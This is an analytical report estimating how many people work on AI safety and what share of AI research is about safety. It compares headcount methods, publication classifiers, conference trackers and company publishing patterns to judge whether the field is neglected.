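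The shift towards academia may already be over. Among all new computing PhDs from US universities in the fixed group, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025.

A first job in academia is often temporary. In 2025, departments reported the previous positions of 76 newly hired postdoctoral researchers, and 57 of them (75%) had just finished a PhD, compared with only 17% of new assistant professors. So some of the 145 who stayed in academia in 2024 will probably move to industry a few years later.

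### Faculty

Faculty matter mainly because they supervise the next generation of researchers. Computing departments in the US and Canada reported 6,683 faculty in 2024–25, nearly two-thirds of them in tenure-track posts (permanent jobs or jobs that can become permanent). This total is a poor count of AI researchers because it covers every branch of computing and includes people who only teach. It also can't be compared with the totals in earlier editions of the AI Index because the method changed.

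Departments expected to have 7,101 faculty a year later, but the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that the next survey showed a fall at every tenure-track rank. In a fixed group of 89 departments, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6%, associate professors 1.1% and full professors 5.4%. Departments again plan to expand, and expect 11.5% more assistant professors the following year, but there is good reason to be sceptical because their last forecast of growth was wrong.

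Only 7.5% of departing faculty left for industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to other universities. Universities have more trouble recruiting faculty than keeping them. They failed to fill 85 of 388 assistant professor posts, and the most common reason given for unfilled faculty posts was that candidates turned down offers. If this continues, a shortage of supervisors could limit the number of new PhDs, however many students apply.

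### Authors and inventors around the world

Degrees only show who might do research. The company Zeki Data instead counts people with visible AI output, such as research papers, data repositories and new models. Stanford HAI reports that Zeki's figures for 2025 include 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart add up to about 523,000 people.

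This measure tracks research ability more closely than any count of students does, and it includes people who learned AI without a relevant degree. But the threshold for inclusion is fairly low, given that the chart labels these people "top" talent. Software engineering and healthcare are among their most common specialisms, so many of them apply AI to other fields.

Counting only people with a PhD moves India from second place to fifth, behind Canada. About 42% of the US group have one, compared with 51% in the United Kingdom, 26% in Germany and 19% in India. That leaves about 93,000 people in the US, 18,000 in the UK, 12,500 in Germany and 9,300 in India. Across all 21 countries, roughly 194,000 people remain.

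Zeki's data and the OECD's graduate figures both omit China, which is a serious gap because China produces more AI publications than any other country and contributed 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Using a "world" total without China overstates safety's share unless the safety count also excludes China.

The OECD figures also leave out India, so Zeki's count is the only one of these sources that covers Indian researchers. Europe has better data. The UK, Germany and France together produced 3,052 ICT PhDs in 2023, slightly more than the US. Zeki counts about 165,000 authors and inventors in the ten European countries it covers, three-quarters as many as in the US. Measuring AI talent by US graduates alone therefore misses much of it.

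### Migration

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. However, its chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall even when just as many people arrive. For example, if 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If 1,000 arrive the next year and 970 leave, the net flow is 30, a 90% drop.

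In the chart, the US net gain of authors and inventors peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly flows, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people a year at the peak and 310 in 2025. Even the peak annual gain is less than 2% of the authors and inventors now in the US. India has the largest net loss, at 16.9 on the same scale.

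Migration figures show where researchers work, but they are almost no help in estimating how many there are in the world. They are useful for comparing countries, for instance when a government wants to know whether it can hire enough testers. The fall in migration also matters for the future supply of researchers, because more than half of the people who earn PhDs in AI software subjects in the US come from abroad.

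### Which series to use

The number of new AI PhDs is the best available measure of how fast research talent is growing. Zeki's count is a better measure of how many researchers there are, because more than half of the authors and inventors Zeki counts in the US have no PhD. The AI Index gives Zeki's total only for 2025, which isn't enough to measure growth.

Enrolment is the worst choice for either purpose because it changes years before the number of researchers does and responds to the job market for programmers. It can also make safety look less neglected when no more people are working on it. If computer science enrolment falls 12.4% and the number of safety researchers stays the same, the ratio of safety researchers to students rises 14%.

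The number of new AI PhDs rose about 10% a year between 2022 and 2024. The growth test should compare this rate with growth in the number of new AI PhDs who take safety jobs each year. Growth below 10% would suggest neglect, while growth above it would mean that safety was attracting a rising share of new AI PhDs. The number of master's graduates in AI software subjects grew 35% a year, so using that rate instead could make safety look neglected even while its share of new PhDs was rising. Neither rate should be compared with growth in the whole safety workforce, because both cover only new graduates and the workforce includes people who joined in earlier years. PhD counts also miss people who enter safety through fellowships and other training programmes.

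For the share test, a hypothetical 1,000 safety researchers outside China would make up about 0.2% of Zeki's total. If all of them had PhDs, they would make up 0.5% of its PhD holders. Either share would be evidence of neglect only if it were below a justified target.

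## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Most attempts to count AI safety workers start with a list of organisations that do safety work. The person counting estimates how many staff each has, multiplies that by the fraction of staff time spent on safety, and adds up the results. An institute with 40 staff who spend a quarter of their time on safety contributes 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

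Leaving an organisation off the list always makes the total too low. The estimated fraction of an organisation's staff who work on safety can be too high or too low, and an error in it affects the total most when the employer is large.

### McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese has published the most detailed headcounts. In 2022 he estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the total at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

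McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and research output, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its FTEs. The table gives only that final number, so readers can't check the staff estimate and the safety fraction separately.

The rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without the 25 at three groups marked as closed in 2024. McAleese originally published a total of 620, but a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and he replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The non-technical rows add up to 489, slightly less than the 500 in his text.

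In 2022, McAleese also fitted a growth curve that predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The new count is 25% higher, but this is weak evidence that the field grew faster than he expected, because he also found organisations that weren't on his earlier list. His 2025 list includes 39 technical organisations that already existed in 2022, but his 2022 list had only 20.

The non-technical counts are even harder to compare. In 2022, after readers objected to his first figures, McAleese counted 4 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The 2025 table lists 25, which a researcher at the centre considers far too many. So at least some of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work comes from looser counting.

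### Errors in the 2025 table

The 21 smallest technical entries, with three FTEs or fewer each, add up to 48 FTEs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has 50. Counting staff accurately at the large employers therefore matters more than finding a few more tiny groups.

McAleese's guesses are also weakest for the large employers. He lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15% of the technical total. Several readers found these figures surprisingly low, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had used the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). He accepted that this leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time.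 It probably also leaves out much preparedness work.

The count has a similar problem with universities. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the table puts at 10 FTEs, estimated the true figure at 18. He also objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do the same research without using the label. McAleese agreed. His count entirely omits, to use his example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

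This omission may be getting worse. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the field, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Ordinary machine learning departments are much more likely to employ people who work on robustness than people who work on agent foundations.

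Chinese researchers are mostly missing too. The technical table has only one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The member of the Berkeley centre pointed out that the table omits other Chinese groups that openly describe their work as AI safety.

Other errors make the count too high. The researcher at the Leverhulme Centre guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of highly advanced AI, and expected the same problem at other institutes with broad interests, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he could lower the figure. The technical table also includes 48 FTEs at three organisations that train or host researchers: MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety. Some of those researchers may already be in the table under another employer.

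One commenter tried to estimate the overall error from McAleese's revisions. His 2022 figures implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 figures imply more than 100 for the same year. If he keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, the current count is probably missing people too. The commenter suggested the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

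McAleese answered that the longer list explained only part of the revision. The rest came from a change in how he estimated each organisation's past size. That change isn't evidence of missing people, so the revisions don't support a range as high as the commenter's. The complaints about companies and universities are better evidence of an undercount.

### What the 21% growth rate measures

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. For the earlier figures, he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. His 2010 count therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which was founded that year. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

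Under this assumption, the growth rate depends almost entirely on when people founded organisations. If Anthropic had doubled its safety staff every year since 2021, the curve would look the same.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on how past staff numbers are estimated. If every organisation is fixed at its 2025 size, the table gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022, which implies growth of 16% a year to reach 604. In 2022, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation started small and added staff at a steady pace. If each group in the new table started with one person and grew steadily to its 2025 size, the 2022 total would be about 158, and growth since then would be 56% a year. His two published headcounts (300 and 604) give 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from the newer list being longer.

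McAleese searched in 2025, so all of these methods probably miss organisations that closed years ago. Missing them would make the early totals too low and the estimated growth too high, which is the opposite of the error from assuming fixed staff sizes.

McAleese reports that non-technical work grew about 30% a year, but also that a straight line fits the data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time and 30% can only be an average. He notes that the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. This is useful evidence of interest in the subject, but an established policy researcher can add the tag without changing what they work on.

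### The 80,000 Hours estimates

80,000 Hours used a more elaborate method in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), which combined three estimates of the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working directly on existential risk from AI. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
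|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate of relevant academic work, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product. This gave 312 technical FTEs and 107 in governance and strategy, or about 400 in total, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. He also estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but the interval for that figure ran from 2 to 2,357.

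The estimate replaced an earlier figure of 300, and Hilton warned that the increase reflected better estimation rather than new recruits. He had spent about two days on the new figure and thought more work would be pointless, since the field was highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400. That is reasonable for career advice, but the estimate is almost useless for measuring growth, because the field could double in size and still be within the original interval.

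80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a much higher current figure of "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks, and says McAleese's 1,100 may be an undercount. It gives no breakdown by organisation. Its count is also broader than Hilton's, since some of these people work on risks other than power-seeking AI. The rise from 400 to a few thousand therefore reflects both real growth and a wider definition.

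### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Much of the gap between estimates in the hundreds and estimates in the thousands depends on how many academics are included. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) examined this question. Counts of people who explicitly worked on AI safety already varied widely at the time. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be full-time. A review of the previous year's research covered about 110 researchers. AI Watch listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

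Leech then estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the relevant part of their work, he used the formula

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work that is on capabilities and S the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with controlling far more advanced systems.

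If, for illustration, C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%, the relevant share is 2.8%, or about 2,500 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that this indirect work was 80% less effective than research aimed at the problem, so those 2,500 would count as about 500. With a 95% discount, they would count as about 125. Leech warned readers not to trust his own averages because the inputs were so uncertain. He claimed only that the academic contribution was probably about as large as that of the explicit safety field.

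The argument has some support from history. Academics developed adversarial training, which makes models more robust by training them on inputs designed to fool them, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Neither started as a project of the small community worried about existential risk.

Commenters mostly accepted that academic work helped but thought Leech had overrated it. One argued that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to solve something else would rarely solve its core problems. He credited the explicit safety field with about 70% of the value of all the work, which implies a discount far above 80%. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. This is a good objection to counting every loosely related researcher, but a weaker one to counting people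 who make models robust to attack, since safety organisations also hire people to do that.

Leech himself still thought AI safety was highly neglected after including the academics.

### Headcounts from 2026

There doesn't seem to be a new headcount of the whole field for 2026. In February, 80,000 Hours repeated its estimate of a "few thousand" people. In March, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people, but it is based on a rough estimate of how AI companies are staffed and is too imprecise to update McAleese's figures.

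*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the number of researchers on each team at frontier developers, leaving out staff who build products on top of existing models. These counts would replace the weakest guesses in McAleese's table and let readers directly compare, for example, the number of people who train a model with the number who guard against its misuse.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) counts individuals instead of relying on how organisations describe themselves. It uses LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many machine learning researchers work at consulting firms, then checks their ability with a multi-day work trial. It looks for people who could do safety work, so its estimate doesn't belong in a count of people already doing it. But a similar search could find safety researchers whose employers aren't on any list of safety organisations.

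### A narrow and a broad total

Recalculating McAleese's total under a narrow and a broad definition of safety is the easiest way to see how the definition affects the count. The narrow definition mainly covers work on catastrophic risks, and the broad one adds work such as robustness and fairness at any employer.

| Step | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the rows for active organisations (604 + 489) | 1,093 | 1,093 |
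| Raise the Berkeley centre from 10 to 18 and Google DeepMind from 30 to 40 | +18 | +18 |
| Remove the three organisations that train or host researchers | −48 | 0 |
| Count only a quarter of the staff at six institutions with wide remits | −98 | 0 |
| Assume the four companies have twice as many people on broad safety | 0 | +100 |
| Assume 2% of other researchers with PhDs spend half their time on safety | 0 | +1,940 |
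| Assume China adds a quarter as many of these researchers again | 0 | +485 |
| Total | 965 | 3,636 |

The six institutions are the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Stanford HAI and the European AI Office. Only the Leverhulme figure is based on an insider's estimate. The 2% applies to the roughly 194,000 AI authors and inventors with PhDs whom Zeki Data counted outside China. A few of them already appear in McAleese's table, but its university groups have only about 130 FTEs, so the overlap is small.

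The narrow total is only 12% below McAleese's, because his list is mostly organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. The broad total matches 80,000 Hours' "few thousand", but this doesn't confirm either figure, because two-thirds of the broad total comes from the assumptions about researchers elsewhere. The total would be about 2,400 if 1% of those researchers worked half-time on safety, and about 7,300 if 5% did.

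The broad total is also useless for the share test. Most of it comes from assuming that safety has a certain share of researchers, so dividing it by the number of researchers would mostly give back the assumed share.

### The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers

In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of 1 to 1,000. McAleese thought the number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

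His 2025 count gives very different ratios depending on which AI researchers it is compared with. Without the Peking University group, the count is 594 technical FTEs. That is one for every 880 of the 523,000 authors and inventors in Zeki's count, or one for every 330 of those with a PhD. If only 10,000 people outside China (an invented figure) advance the state of the art, the ratio is 1 to 17.

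A fair ratio needs equally strict rules for counting both groups. Zeki's count includes many people who only apply AI to other fields, so comparing it with full-time staff at safety organisations exaggerates the imbalance. McAleese's strict definition of capabilities research is a better match for his safety count, but nobody can apply it without knowing what researchers inside the companies do.

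### Is safety growing as fast as AI research?

The result of the growth test depends on what technical safety FTEs are compared with. New AI PhDs in the US and Canada increased about 10% a year from 2022 to 2024, and US master's graduates in AI software subjects increased 35%. The number of papers accepted at ten AI conferences grew about 37% a year between 2023 and 2025. The table shows how much the ratio of technical safety FTEs to each of these would change in a year.

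| Estimated growth in technical safety FTEs | Against new PhDs (10%) | Against master's graduates (35%) | Against accepted papers (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%: fixed staff sizes, 2022–2025 | +5% | −14% | −15% |
| 21%: McAleese's fitted curve | +10% | −10% | −12% |
| 26%: his two headcounts | +15% | −7% | −8% |
| 56%: steady growth within each organisation | +42% | +16% | +14% |

At McAleese's estimated growth rate of 21%, the number of people working on AI safety is growing faster than the number of new PhDs, but more slowly than the numbers of master's graduates and papers. If safety organisations grew steadily after they were founded, it is growing faster than all three.

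None of the comparisons is like for like. New graduates are only the newest part of a workforce. When a workforce grows at a constant rate, the number of people it adds each year grows at the same rate. The comparison with graduates would therefore be fair if both growth rates had been steady for many years, but two years of PhD data can't establish that. Paper counts measure output, which can rise without any new researchers if each one writes more.

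A commenter on McAleese's analysis looked instead at companies and papers. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. He concluded that capabilities research was growing 30% to 40% a year, faster than safety research. Doubling every two years does imply growth of about 41% a year, but OpenAI's total includes all employees, not just researchers.

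A convincing sign of neglect would be that the number of safety workers, counted twice with the same list and rules, grew more slowly than the number of AI researchers, counted just as consistently. Equal or faster growth would count against neglect on this test. McAleese's figures can't yet show which is true, because the choice of how to fill in past staff numbers changes his growth rate by more than the difference between the growth rates of PhDs and papers.

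## Safety's share of published AI research

Papers are easier to count than people because they are public, and anyone who doubts a count can classify the same papers again. Safety also looks much less neglected when measured by papers. The number of safety papers at ten leading conferences grew about 180% a year between 2023 and 2025, while the highest estimate of growth in safety staff was 56%. The two rates can differ because most safety papers now come from people outside the organisations that headcounts cover. Some research also began to count as safety only when the people doing it switched to studying chatbots.

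### How to classify a paper

Measuring safety's share of AI research requires choosing a corpus (the set of papers to search), defining safety, and applying that definition to thousands of titles and abstracts. Keyword searches aren't enough, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term.

ETO trained a classifier to sort every English-language AI article in its database as safety or not. Staff at its parent centre in Georgetown first read a sample of articles and labelled each one. ETO then wrote rules that predicted the staff's labels from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. It kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out were about safety. ETO used these rules to label more articles, which staff had not read, and trained the classifier on those rough labels.

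Newer studies skip the training and give the definition to a language model. For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used two models to sort 69,290 papers. The first picked out 3,172 that might be about safety. The second, which had a longer prompt with examples of borderline cases, assessed how central safety was to each of those papers. It removed 990 in which safety was a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

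Classification errors distort a count more when the category is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, or about 20 papers. It classifies about 98% of the papers correctly but counts 38 safety papers, almost twice the true number.

Silva and Oduro checked for such mistakes by having an unrelated model repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether the first pass should keep a paper. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep the paper, but much of that agreement would happen by chance, since most papers pass this step. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

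One of the researchers then read the papers the models disagreed on, and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes about centrality. All 18 of the original model's mistakes in the first pass were papers it should have dropped, so that pass tends to overcount. Nobody checked the papers the models agreed on, so any mistakes they share are still in the totals.

### Three measurements

ETO covers the most research and uses the broadest definition, which includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, and estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number of safety articles grew 312% over that period.

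ETO has since updated its Research Almanac, the online tool that holds these data, to cover 2019 to 2024. The new country tables imply that safety's share is about 3%. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles.

The apparent rise from 2% to 3% is partly rounding. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022. The figures for other subjects in ETO's *The state of global AI research* imply about 1.24 million AI articles in the same years, which makes safety's share 2.4%. The real increase may therefore be about half a percentage point. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition also has more accurate data on where authors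 work, which could affect the country tables.

Safety's share of AI articles differs a lot between countries. It is about 4.5% for articles with an American author, 3.2% with a British author, 1.5% with a Chinese author and 1.2% with an Indian author. Safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists. However, according to ETO's *Documentation*, the Almanac omits articles without an English title or abstract, so the Chinese figure is weak evidence about research published in Chinese.

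The other two measurements cover only conferences, where much of the best-known machine learning research appears. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on LessWrong, introduced a tracker of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model sorted all 55,794 papers these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. Silva and Oduro cover ten conferences: the same three, another on AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics. Both studies define safety narrowly, putting fairness and ordinary reliability in separate categories.

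| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place when the tracker appeared. This makes growth in 2026 look smaller than it was. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025 and 12,000 in 2026, an increase of about 70%. If safety's share at these two conferences in 2025 was close to the average for all three, the number of safety papers they accepted more than doubled.

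The two studies' close agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into almost the same four categories, so they probably made some of the same mistakes.

Some of the jump after 2023 also comes from how Silva and Oduro classify papers. They count research on attacks that fool a narrow image-recognition model as reliability, but count the same kind of research on a language model as safety. The work of a researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore start to count as safety, even though the researcher's specialism hadn't changed. Many researchers probably made this switch once chatbots became popular. The rule is defensible because chatbots are the more capable systems, but it means that not all the growth is new effort.

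### Why the broadest definition gives the lowest share

ETO has the broadest definition but the lowest share, mainly because its figure is an average over 2019 to 2024, and most of the growth at conferences came after 2023. Over the same six years, the tracker's share is only 1.9% (585 of 31,566 papers). Silva and Oduro's share for 2020 to 2024 is 1.8%. ETO's share is higher than both, as expected from its broader definition.

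The difference would be larger still if both counts used the same corpus. ETO's total includes many papers that apply AI to other fields, whereas conference papers are more often about AI itself. Medicine alone accounts for about 10% of ETO's total, more than three times safety's share. At the ten conferences in 2025, including ethics papers with safety papers raises the share from 6.4% to 12.4%. ETO would leave out most of the privacy research in that combined total, but would add robustness and explainability papers that Silva and Oduro put under reliability.

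Different definitions of safety research can classify the same papers very differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of those safety papers in their own corpus, where their first pass had labelled only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The last group included research on "conservative" reinforcement learning, which uses safety vocabulary in another sense.

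Someone could truthfully report safety's share as 2%, 3%, 6%, 8% or 12%, depending on the corpus, years and definition they use, so a share is almost meaningless without all three.

### What safety papers are about

Interpretability is the largest subject in both conference studies. The other large subjects are alignment training, red-teaming and adversarial robustness.

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
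|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| Other subjects | 166 | 209 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

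Control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to), biological risk, scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities together account for 101 of the tracker's safety papers, or 4%, and about one in every 550 papers the conferences accepted. These subjects are close to the worries that lead people to call safety neglected, so an overall share of 8.3% offers them little reassurance.

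Still, the lowest numbers understate the amount of work. Each paper in the table counts under only one subject, so a study that monitors a deceptive model might appear under monitoring and not under control. Control is also a young subject, and the tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Paper counts also miss much preparedness work, and researchers may withhold results on biological risk that could help an attacker.

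The opposite problem affects interpretability. Silva and Oduro count any interpretability research that gives general insight into how models reason, even if it uses toy models and has no stated connection to preventing harm. Excluding interpretability lowers safety's share in the tracker for all years combined from 4.2% to 3.0%. Excluding alignment training as well lowers it to 2.2%.

Classification rules also affect which subjects appear to have dominated safety research. According to the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, probably because they put robustness research on image models under reliability. With only 34 safety papers that year, reclassifying a few changes the percentages a lot.

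### Who writes them

In 2019, five of the tracker's nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The number of connected papers rose 30-fold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%. The tracker's description of the share as "slightly shrinking" understates this fall, although nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting percentage. Across all years, about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers have a connection, which implies that about a third of those up to 2025 did. The 2026 share was therefore about half the earlier average.

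The tracker found these connections by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list, and a language model then checked every match. This method missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would barely change the result for 2026.

Acknowledged funding is very concentrated. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Google DeepMind staff co-authored 107 papers but led only 42. The training programme MATS led 48, more than any other organisation.

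The fall in the backed share is good news on the share and growth tests, because it means ordinary machine learning researchers have taken up safety without a specialist organisation paying them to. It also supports the complaint that headcounts based on lists of safety organisations miss many people. But the hidden workforce is smaller than the number of papers suggests. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 78% of the 20,690 people who wrote safety or ethics papers between 2020 and 2025 had written only one. Many were probably students, or researchers who spend most of their time on something else.

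If outsiders already write five-sixths of safety papers, a funder achieves less by paying for more papers of the same kind than it did in 2019, and might achieve more by persuading some of those outsiders to work on control or dangerous capabilities. The tracker similarly recommends prioritizing the quality and relevance of research over the number of papers.

### What companies publish

Companies publish a higher proportion of safety papers than universities do, at least within research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 1,178 about safety and reliability,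 a broad category that also included ethics, privacy and policy.

A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares seem to be 20% and 14% in an appendix table because its row for all generative AI research leaves out the safety papers. Adding them back gives the totals used elsewhere in the study.

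The 17% is safety's share of the research that companies publish, which may differ from its share of all the research they do. Companies can keep capabilities research secret for commercial reasons while publishing safety research that helps their reputation, which would raise safety's share of published work. They can also suppress safety findings that might harm a product. Several of the institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, so published work may be becoming less representative of company research.

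Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, which describe how a developer tested a new model before releasing it and are among the main public records of preparedness work. Their data also lack the InstructGPT paper, one of OpenAI's most cited, because of a gap in the database they used.

The companies' safety research mostly dealt with aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on areas where deployed systems can do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with any of these areas, compared with 6% at the universities. Four papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, two of the main ways companies keep their products safe. Most of that work probably goes unpublished, so the lack of papers doesn't show that nobody does it.

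*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a personal blog post from January 2026, tracked how safety's share of research changed at three AI companies. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model estimated from each title alone how likely the work was to be about safety. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

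This is weak evidence that Anthropic does less safety work than before. As the post acknowledges, the company may have begun to write more about its products. Safety's share would then fall even if Anthropic published as much on safety as before. Titles are also poor evidence of content, and a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an indexed paper.

### Does a safety paper make AI safer?

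None of these classifiers measures whether research works. The tracker uses each paper's title and abstract to score how central safety is to the paper, but not how much the paper reduces any serious risk. Its creators wanted to add a score for risk reduction, but found that language models were bad at judging it and that people's judgments could contradict each other.

The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* examined benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A higher safety score may therefore show only that a model is more capable, so a safety label isn't enough to identify safety research.

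Researchers can check whether a gain in a safety score reflects more than general progress by comparing it with the change in general ability. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score for truthfulness from 60 to 70. If its score for general knowledge rises by a similar amount, the model may only have learned more facts. If general knowledge stays the same, the method probably improved truthfulness in particular. A gain in general ability may still be useful, but any developer would have wanted it, so it is poor evidence of extra effort on safety.

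The 2024 results came from models that are long out of date, and they don't show which of today's benchmarks have this flaw. But the concern has since influenced how people count papers. Silva and Oduro cite *Safetywashing* as a reason for excluding general reliability improvements from their safety category. Under ETO's definition, a paper is also less likely to count as safety research if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value.

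In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers still rely on benchmarks or other automated metrics, about 1% study people, and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Automated metrics are a sensible way to test whether a safeguard blocks known attacks, for example, but they are much less useful for judging whether it will withstand new kinds of attack or how it affects ordinary users.

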